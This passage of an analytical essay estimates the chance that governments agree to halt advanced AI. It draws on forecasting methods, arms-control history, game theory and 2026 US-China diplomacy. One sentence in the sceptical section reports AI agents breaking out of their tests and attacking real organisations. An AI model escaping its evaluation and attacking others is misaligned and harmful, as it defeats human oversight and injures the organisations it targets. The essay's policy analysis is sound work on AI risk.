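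Both pauses came after the deadline, so they don't show that 2.5% was wrong. But they show that the forecast was little help with the broader question most readers probably had in mind, whether an AI company would ever stop training for safety. In February 2025, Manifold traders gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause AI capabilities research before 2027. The events of 2026 fall within that period, but whether they count again depends on the wording. Kalshi's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* (2024), a real-money market, relied on the New York Times to settle the answer, so its traders were betting partly on what the newspaper would print.

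A panel can discuss the reasons for its forecasts as well as make them. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, brought together about 20 experts and professional forecasters for two days. The participants imagined different versions of 2030, worked out which developments might lead to each, and forecast those developments. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

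One group described a route to a lasting pause in which terrorists use an AI system to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty that bans very large training runs. China resists at first, then signs to keep its access to AI chips. The story assumes that China is at least five years behind and hasn't matched GPT-4. Chinese companies have since passed GPT-4, so readers can see that this particular route is much less plausible than it looked in 2023, which they couldn't have seen from a percentage alone.

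### Accuracy on rare events

We can learn little from forecasters' scores about how well they predict rare political events. The Metaculus community gave a 1% chance that the United States and China would be party to an AI treaty by 2025, and it received 98.2 out of a possible 100 points when they were not, but hardly anyone could have got that question badly wrong.

A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 5%. A forecaster who says 5% will score 0.0475 on average, and one who says 2% will score 0.0484. The difference is less than a thousandth of a point, although changing the estimate for a halt from 2% to 5% could move it from below alignment to above it in the ranking.

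It also takes many questions to tell the two forecasters apart. If 100 unrelated events each have a 5% chance, five should happen on average. But there is a 12% chance that two or fewer will, in which case the forecaster who said 2% every time will look right. Forecasters can't be tested on even 100 international halts, because there haven't been that many.

Trump's nomination is evidence against the 2% estimate, but a single case can't prove it wrong, since events with a 2% chance do happen one time in fifty. His victory was six times as likely if his chance was 12% as if it was 2%, so someone who had found both numbers equally believable should afterwards have favoured 12% by six to one.

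Questions about human survival have an extra problem, because forecasts can be scored only if people survive. Suppose the chance of a halt by 2040 is 10%, and that without one there is a 50% chance of extinction before then. A halt then occurs in about 18% of the futures in which people survive to score the forecasts. A forecaster who believes these numbers and cares only about their score should therefore say 18% rather than 10%. Few Metaculus users probably do this, but the incentive to misreport is strongest for those who think AI is most likely to cause extinction.

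### A procedure for making the estimate

Each method can go badly wrong, but mostly for different reasons, so a forecaster can use them to check one another. In practice that means something like this:

1. Write down the event, the deadline and how anyone would know that it had happened. "The United States and China agree to a halt" is too vague. "By the end of 2031, both are bound by an agreement that bans training AI smarter than humans" is much better.
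2. Make separate estimates from Laplace's rule with a believable first-year chance, from at least two reference classes, and from a short list of conditional stages. Do this before looking at what anyone else thinks.
3. Look up the platforms' forecasts, and adjust them for looser wording and different dates. If the 9% for a US-China limit before 2029 reflects a constant yearly chance, it becomes about 17% over five years. The chance of a halt should be lower.
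4. Do the same for alignment, with the same deadline and about as many stages.
5. Give a range instead of a single number. With 4% to 9% from the repaired version of Laplace's rule and something below 17% from Metaculus, a forecaster might write down 3% to 15% for an agreement within five years. If the range for alignment overlaps with the range for the whole halt route, the forecaster doesn't yet know which is likelier.
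6. Record the date, the reasons and what would change the estimate, with amounts. "I would double this if both governments let inspectors into their data centres" is a commitment that other people can check later.

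## What past bans and refusals of technology suggest

The atomic bomb is the obvious case to start with. Governments thought it could decide wars, some of its inventors thought it could end civilisation, and diplomats tried to restrain it almost at once.

### Nuclear weapons and tests

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own every dangerous atomic facility in the world, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, the talks failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Britain, France and China had tested their own by 1964.

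In 1958 Ireland proposed a more modest goal at the United Nations: stopping more countries from getting the bomb. Governments took ten years to turn this into the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The five countries that already had bombs could keep them. Other members promised not to build any and accepted inspections, in return for help with nuclear power and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. France and China stayed out until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

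Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than people once expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and more than fifty years later only nine do. Both superpowers wanted to stop the spread, and the United States could offer its allies protection in place of their own bombs. Making the fuel for a bomb also takes large plants, which inspectors and satellites can often find.

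India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped informally in 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviets resumed less than three years later. In 1963 the three countries agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections it would take to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. France and China refused to sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 in France's case and 1980 in China's.

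A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. Even so, the only confirmed nuclear explosions in the next 25 years were by India, Pakistan and North Korea. The older nuclear powers had data from hundreds of earlier tests and could use computer simulations, so they gave up fairly little by stopping.

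### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention was the fastest of the arms treaties. Britain proposed a ban in 1968, President Nixon ended the American weapons programme in 1969, and the convention opened for signature in 1972. Nixon's advisers thought that germ weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. The negotiators also left out the hardest part, which was inspection.

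The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme in 1992, twenty years after his country had signed the treaty. Since a superpower could hide a programme of that size, a signature alone is weak evidence that a government has stopped.

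Negotiators took much longer over chemical weapons. A 1925 treaty banned their use in war but not their production. Serious work on a full ban started in 1980, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, this time with inspectors. Egypt and North Korea have stayed out, and Israel has signed without ratifying. Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, and the United States finished last, in 2023. But Syria joined in 2013 and its forces used sarin, a nerve agent, again in 2017.

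### Refrigerants, genes and cloning

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful case. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments took thirteen years to agree on cuts. Every UN member eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances they set out to control. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, rich countries paid poor ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Somebody cheated in the 2010s, but the ozone layer could survive a few years of illegal production. Scientists noticed the extra gas in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again.

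The best-known scientific pause began in July 1974, when a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. The pause lasted only about seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and researchers expected to resume soon. It is good evidence that scientists can stop briefly, but it provides very little evidence about whether rival governments could stop for decades.

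Human cloning and germline editing (changing genes in a way that children inherit) are more puzzling, because people have mostly left them alone without a global treaty. Countries began negotiating a cloning ban at the UN in 2001 but agreed only on a nonbinding declaration in 2005. Many countries have their own bans, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In her AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI, Katja Grace points out that genetically altering people could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue it even without explicit coordination. But the benefit would take at least twenty years to arrive, which probably makes it much easier to resist.

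### The talks on autonomous weapons

The closest case involving AI concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. Diplomats have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by 2026. That year, countries meeting in Geneva instead agreed to spend two more years working out a possible accord, without committing to binding limits, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, and campaigners say most countries supported work towards a treaty. They accuse Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.

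Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A halt to advanced AI could avoid that problem by starting with the United States and China, but that wouldn't help if the most capable states are the ones that object, as they seem to be here. Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that an army doesn't expect its own drones to wipe out its country, whereas a government that feared superintelligence would be protecting itself by agreeing to one.

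### The features that matter for AI

The ratings in this table are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Case | Military value | Commercial value | Capable actors | Can others see violations? | Substitute | Does one violation defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Low | A dozen or more states | Usually | An ally's protection | No |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | High | None | Five states | Yes | Underground tests | No |
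| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Low | Many states | Rarely | Nuclear weapons | Possibly, in a pandemic |
| Chemical weapons | Limited | Low | Many states | Use yes, production less so | Conventional weapons | No |
| CFCs | Low | High | Dozens of producers | Yes | Other chemicals | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Unclear | Unclear in 1974 | A few laboratories | Rarely | Safer experiments | Possibly |
| Cloning, germline editing | Low | Modest | Many clinics | Rarely | Embryo screening | No |
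| Autonomous weapons | High | Modest | Many states | Rarely | Remote control | No |
| AI smarter than humans | Very high | Very high | Few, for now | Partly | Specialised AI, in part | Yes, if it is misaligned |

Governments mostly gave up things they didn't badly want or could replace. For example, they kept nuclear weapons but gave up atmospheric tests, which they could move underground. A technology's usefulness seems to have mattered more than its danger, since nuclear weapons were the most dangerous of these technologies and also the hardest to restrain.

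Advanced AI looks hard to halt by this standard, because it combines very high military value with very high commercial value, and none of the earlier technologies did. The main factors in favour of a halt are that few organisations can build the most capable systems today and that they need large data centres to do it. In these respects, AI is more like uranium enrichment than germ weapons.

### The case for optimism

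A list of treaties leaves out most cases of restraint, because people often drop a technology without signing anything. Grace argues that people who call technology inevitable overestimate economic forces. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

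She also questions whether superintelligence is valuable at all. If it would probably destroy the world when asked to do anything, it is worth less than nothing to its owner, and nobody has a selfish reason to build it except by mistake. This is a good argument about people who share her estimate of the danger, but a company that thinks the risk is 5% and the profits are enormous has a very strong reason to continue. So does a government that wants the profitable systems that come just before superintelligence, since it can't tell exactly where the danger starts.

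AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Rick Korzekwa summarises three of them in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments. Safety rules have made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Ethics boards kept companies from deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines, though such trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month.

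Korzekwa thinks social norms explain much of this restraint, especially where regulators could enforce them. A drug company that had broken the rules by infecting volunteers might not have survived the scandal. Regulators also have a strong incentive to be cautious, because they get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good.

His biggest doubt about applying this to AI is whether anyone was really tempted to cool the planet, since everybody would benefit and no company could charge for it, whereas AI companies can charge for what they build. Norms can also weaken quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on research into cooling the planet, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. The project has also done less work on the cases most like an AI halt. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not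 pursued* lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons as plausible examples that nobody there has investigated.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has collected a wider range of cases. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he describes abandoned plans for nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He counts between 31 and 38 countries that started or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and says most gave them up. He also thinks that historians undercount restraint, because people remember the weapons that armies built but largely forget cancelled projects, or decide afterwards that they would never have worked.

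Some abandoned technologies would not have worked anyway, so their abandonment isn't evidence of restraint. Maas suggests that American drivers gave up electric cars in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. He says that many of the roughly 160 candidate cases on his list still need further analysis, so dividing the successes by 160 would not give a reliable base rate. He also doesn't claim that restraining AI would be easy. Past projects were often easier to abandon because they took a long time and made no money along the way, whereas AI makes money at every stage.

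Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can do very expensive and painful things when they have to, and cite the Allied victory in the Second World War as proof. The United States spent $296 billion on the war in about four years, or roughly $4 trillion in today's money, according to Epsilon Theory, a commentary newsletter. In 1943 the war took up 37% of the American economy. Monitoring chips and closing some data centres would cost far less.

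The comparison with the Allied war effort is a good answer to the objection that a halt would be too expensive, but cost isn't the main obstacle. The Allies were fighting enemies who had already attacked them, and fear of those enemies made them develop new weapons faster. They built the atomic bomb in a race against a German project that turned out to be far behind. A halt would require rivals to trust each other enough to stop, before most voters have seen any harm.

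The book also cites the Cold War and the ozone layer as crises that humanity handled effectively, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point to how much governments already regulate, from uranium enrichment to hairdressing, which requires a licensing exam in every American state. This shows that a government can restrain its own citizens, but not that two governments can restrain each other. France, for example, kept building nuclear plants while Italy banned them.

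### The failure rate of non-proliferation

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity has done a "pretty good job" of managing nuclear proliferation for eighty years. They note that even North Korea has never used its bombs against an enemy. They also say that another eighty years before superintelligence might be enough.

That is a success for nuclear weapons, because a bomb in storage kills nobody. A misaligned superintelligence could be fatal as soon as somebody builds and runs it, so the relevant number is how many countries have built the bomb. Since the treaty of 1968, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the nuclear powers, and South Africa built six bombs before dismantling them. (Israel probably had its first bomb slightly earlier.) That is four countries in 58 years, or one every fourteen or fifteen years. If new builders of superintelligence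 appeared at that rate, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 50%, and through thirty years about 13%.

Maas's count of abandoned programmes raises a similar worry. Given that count and the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, roughly 70% of the countries that tried or considered building them stopped short. If six countries could build superintelligence and each independently had a 70% chance of refraining, the chance that all six would refrain would be 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%.

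Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably answer that countries wanted the bomb because it made them safer, while nobody would want a machine that kills its makers. If governments believed this, fewer would try to build one, and the others would try much harder to stop those that did. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. The great powers put up with India's and Pakistan's bombs partly because they had other uses for those countries, and they might be less tolerant if their own survival were at stake. But the United States considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it, so force has mostly been an option against weaker countries.

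### What base rate the record supports

The estimate depends mostly on which cases we count. The test ban of 1963 and the treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons all bound both Washington and Moscow. The American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy failed, and so have the talks on autonomous weapons so far. The hydrogen bomb also counts as a failure. In 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested that the United States invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon, but President Truman ordered work to go ahead. With four agreements in seven attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a 5/9, or 56%, chance of success.

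That figure is much too high for a halt. The list certainly leaves out failed proposals, and in all four successes the big powers gave up something they could do without or kept what they already had. Only in the three failures would they have had to forgo a weapon they thought might be decisive. With no successes in three attempts, Laplace's rule gives 1/5, or 20%, but most of that comes from the rule's assumptions. Even if such proposals succeeded 40% of the time, three in a row would fail 22% of the time. The record is therefore a reason not to be very confident in a halt, but we can't use it to distinguish a 2% chance from a 20% one.

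Past bans offer a little more evidence about timing. The four arms treaties and the Montreal Protocol took between about four and thirteen years from the first serious proposal or warning, with a median of about ten. Ten years after the 2023 pause letter would be 2033. If a forecaster accepts the 20% as the chance of an agreement within ten years and assumes a constant annual chance, the chance of one in the next five years is about 11%.

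## Estimating whether governments would agree to a halt

Past bans are consistent with a wide range of values for P(H), the chance that governments agree to a halt in time. A forecaster can narrow the range by asking what American and Chinese leaders would gain from an agreement, then looking at what they said and did about AI in 2026.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, even though both would be better off if they had both cooperated. If AI development works like this, the United States and China will race unless something outside the game stops them.

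The stag hunt gives more reason for hope. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, so a hunter who expects the other to stay should stay too, but one who expects the other to leave should leave first. It is stable for both to stay or for both to leave, and which outcome they get depends on what they expect of each other.

Carlsmith argues that the race could be a stag hunt if the danger is great enough. He illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If your rival is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too, since winning lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and leaves you in charge. But if your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth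 the added risk.

Whether it's worth it depends on how much you would dislike a world run by your rival. Suppose you give extinction a score of 0, a future led by your country 100, a future led by your rival 50, and a shared future 75. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. These scores are invented too. Multiplying each one by the chance of survival gives your expected score:

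| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 90% × 75 = 67.5 | 40% × 50 = 20 |
| You rush | 50% × 100 = 50 | Average of 50 and 20 = 35 |

You do best by matching your rival. Holding back scores 67.5 and rushing scores 50 if your rival holds back, but if they rush, rushing scores 35 and holding back scores 20. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which restraint is stable once both countries have chosen it. It stays stable even if they dislike each other a great deal, because you would still hold back alongside your rival as long as you gave a future under their leadership a score above about 11.

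A mutual halt is hard to reach because you have to choose without knowing what your rival will do. With the scores in the table, you should hold back only if you think there is at least a 46% chance that your rival will. If you score a rival-led future at 20 instead of 50, that threshold rises to 84%. Two hostile governments could therefore both prefer a mutual halt and still race because neither trusts the other enough.

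Carlsmith points out that holding back could also be the best choice whatever the rival does, if a second project adds its own risk of extinction to the first. If the 50% and 60% risks were independent and both countries built superintelligence, humanity would have only a 20% chance of surviving. Your score for joining the race would then be 15, less than the 20 for staying out. But this assumes that the first superintelligence wouldn't prevent the second, which is far from obvious.

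### The leader who doesn't believe in the danger

All these results depend on what leaders believe about the risk, whether or not they are right. A president might think the chance of extinction is only 5% if anyone rushes and 1% if nobody does. With the same scores for each kind of future, rushing alone is worth 95 to this president and mutual restraint about 74. If the rival rushes, joining in is worth about 71 and staying out about 48, so the president does better by rushing whatever the rival does.

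This president is barely in a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual restraint is only three points better than a mutual race. The president might still sign an agreement that reliably bound the other side. If waiting reduced the payoff of restraint by more than three points, for example by delaying cures for diseases, the president would prefer the race even to a perfectly enforced halt. Carlsmith says that a leader like this fits neither game, and one such leader is enough to overturn the result. Even if the other country's leader fears extinction, seeing that the denier will rush gives that leader a reason to rush too.

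Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they say that people who expect a country to reject a ban are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They agree that such a leader might be reckless enough to try to build superintelligence, but they argue that the evidence doesn't support those odds. If one leader still believed them, they say, an alliance of frightened great powers could warn that it would treat any attempt to build it as a threat to its members' lives.

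That answer works for an unconvinced leader of a small country, but not for an unconvinced American or Chinese president, since a global halt needs both of them. The probability of a halt therefore depends heavily on how dangerous these two people think superintelligence is. In Carlsmith's example, a leader must believe that building it first carries a risk of at least about 33% for holding back to be the best reply to a rival who holds back. If leaders think the risk is lower, they can still reach an agreement, but each side needs threats or inspections to make the other keep it.

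### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and talked about AI at least twice. At the White House in September, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the American government's preferred name for AI in general. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

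Two months later, the incident channel was still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi told Trump their countries should coordinate to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

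Taken literally, "almost completely good" puts Trump far below the 33% threshold. A president who was privately alarmed might still hide it to avoid frightening investors or showing weakness to a rival, but forecasters have little evidence besides public statements.

The meeting did produce one agreement. Bessent said both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This limits how armies use AI but not how capable AI can become. Bessent stressed that the competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, and that American companies had to keep their lead.

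Xi's statements sound more favourable to a halt, but he risks little by making them while Washington refuses. He has also promoted open-source AI, which would make a halt harder because nobody can take back all the copies of a model once its developer publishes it. In July he urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI, and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies. When Xi calls for cooperation, he seems to mean wider access to AI at least as much as limits on it. Nothing he said in Shenzhen committed China to stop training any models.

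### Chip controls as an obstacle and as leverage

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China. The rules cover smuggling and Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*.

These controls could make a halt less likely. They help the United States stay ahead, and a country that expects to win has less reason to stop. A halt would also freeze the race while China was behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place.

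But Salib also thinks the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Washington could also offer to relax chip controls for specialised AI in return for limits on the most dangerous kind. More broadly, Carlsmith argues that an agreement doesn't have to be friendly. Countries might sign because of rewards, threats or the fear that a rival will sabotage their projects, so a halt is likelier than both governments deciding it would be wise. But threats between nuclear powers can also start a war.

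Instead of an agreement, some people want the United States to get far enough ahead that it can slow down for safety without losing first place. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". It doesn't require any other country's consent, but the extra time is limited to the size of the lead, and the slowdown gives the rival a strong incentive to catch up.

### The other governments

Many smaller countries want stronger rules. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that issued a declaration at the United Nations in September on keeping humans in control of AI. Neither the United States nor China signed it. The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports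 that in November Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

Support from smaller countries helps with getting other countries to join a halt, but it can't replace agreement from the United States and China, which matter most. Finland could sign a treaty without slowing the leading American and Chinese companies. The smaller countries' best contribution may be to draft a treaty that the two powers could adopt quickly if they changed their minds.

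Their next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump will host in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. In September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create any new bodies for governing AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada planned to argue for more attention to safety. In early December, Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reported that the United States was narrowing the agenda to economic priorities and had not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Trump and Xi will probably meet for a fourth time at the summit, but they have tariff cuts to settle and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

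Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders want a law on AI, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump could still veto it. A law that let the federal government stop dangerous training in the US would be useful preparation for a halt, because a government can hardly promise to restrain its companies if it has no power to do so.

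### The companies that ask for a slowdown

In 2026 several AI companies began asking for limits on their own work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that progress had to slow down enough for safety to keep up. He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

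Employees also called for a slowdown, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports continued warnings from staff who fear that their newest models are becoming too powerful to control.

The government responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it but argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).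 The same is true of countries, so a halt has to be binding.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training a model and let the government block systems that became more capable without matching improvements in safety. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and said it would try a 14-day waiting period. Smaller internal research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

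OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day and proposed limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. They wanted common standards so that careful companies wouldn't lose out to faster ones, and said OpenAI's pause in September had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

None of this amounts to support for a halt. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example on safety, which encourages others to race too. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify this.

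The companies also have a lot to lose. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest in history, according to UA.News. Its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to an unnamed source in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). A halt wouldn't end that revenue, since customers could keep using existing AI, but investors paid for growth and would fight to protect it.

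On balance, the companies' calls probably raise the chance of a halt slightly. A president who wanted a halt could quote the people who build AI, and it's harder to dismiss a warning from someone who loses money by giving it. But the companies also offer governments a milder option that lets development continue, and a worried president might well choose that first.

### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can assume that governments and companies will keep their current positions. The American president opposes international regulation, and his government is tightening chip controls to stay ahead. China talks about cooperation but hasn't offered to stop. The most safety-minded of the large companies rejects a pause. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

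The sceptic can add that governments have already had a scare that might have brought them together. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of their tests and attacked real organisations, and AI reached the top of the agenda for a meeting between the two presidents. The results were a warning channel, a dialogue and a voluntary accord, a very small response compared with a halt.

Doubts about whether a halt would last also make it less likely to begin. Carlsmith notes that if an agreement is likely to fail, the people who would have to negotiate it can see that and may not bother. A president would have to fight investors and the AI companies for an agreement that might collapse within a few years.

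### The case that political will can change quickly

Carlsmith considers political will the most important bottleneck, but he thinks people rely too heavily on the present mood when predicting the future. As AI affects more people's lives and the evidence of danger grows, leaders may find it harder to deny the risk. Leaders have changed position quickly before. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and in December 1987 he signed a treaty with it that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. But both countries kept other missiles that could hit the same targets, so they gave up much less than they would in a halt.

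Trump's opinions also matter for less time than the sceptic's argument suggests. His term ends in January 2029, so someone else will be president for almost three of the five years left to reach an agreement by the end of 2031. Nobody knows who that will be or what they will think about superintelligence.

Proponents also argue that predicting failure helps to cause it. With the scores used earlier, a leader in a stag hunt should hold back if the rival seems 50% likely to do the same, but race if the rival seems only 40% likely to. If advisers keep telling both presidents that the other side is certain to cheat, they can turn a possible agreement into a race. Warnings about the rival already have this effect in Washington, where Trump cites the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules.

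This is a good argument, but it applies only to leaders who already take the danger seriously. The president who believes the risk is 5% would race even if China were certain to hold back, so more trust would not change that decision. Campaigners for a halt therefore have to convince leaders of the risk before it helps much to convince them that rival countries would hold back.

### Putting numbers on the disagreement

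The chance of an agreement by the end of 2031 then depends mainly on three conditional probabilities. The numbers below are invented to show roughly how a sceptic and a proponent might estimate them.

| | Sceptic | Proponent |
|---|---|---|
| The American president comes to believe that racing is likely enough to be fatal | 10% | 40% |
| China's leaders believe it too, given that the president does | 50% | 75% |
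| They sign a halt in time, given that both believe it | 25% | 60% |
| All three | 1.25% | 18% |

The proponent's answer is more than fourteen times the sceptic's. Their largest disagreement is in the first row, where they differ by a factor of four. Both should add perhaps a percentage point or two for agreements that come from threats or bargaining between leaders who aren't convinced.

The repaired version of Laplace's rule and the Metaculus forecasts suggested a probability of about 3% to 15% that governments would agree to a halt within five years. Governments' positions in 2026 fit the lower half of that range better, because neither the US nor China has offered to limit how capable its own AI can become. The estimate shouldn't go much below 3%, though, because a new US president is due in 2029 and how AI will change before then is very uncertain.

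### Observations that would tell the two readings apart

The G20 summit will probably be a poor test. Suppose a sceptic gives a 2% chance that it creates a new body to govern AI, and a proponent gives 5%. If it doesn't create one, as both expect, neither will learn much. If it does, a previously undecided reader should favour the proponent by five to two.

An offer to make a major concession would be much better evidence. If China proposed a ceiling on training and let foreign inspectors into its data centres, an American president who feared superintelligence but distrusted China would have a reason to respond. Refusing to discuss the offer would suggest that distrust was not the main problem, and that the president either doubted the danger or expected to win the race. Similarly, if the United States offered to relax its chip controls in return for a ceiling and China refused, that would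 be evidence of the same kind about China's leaders.

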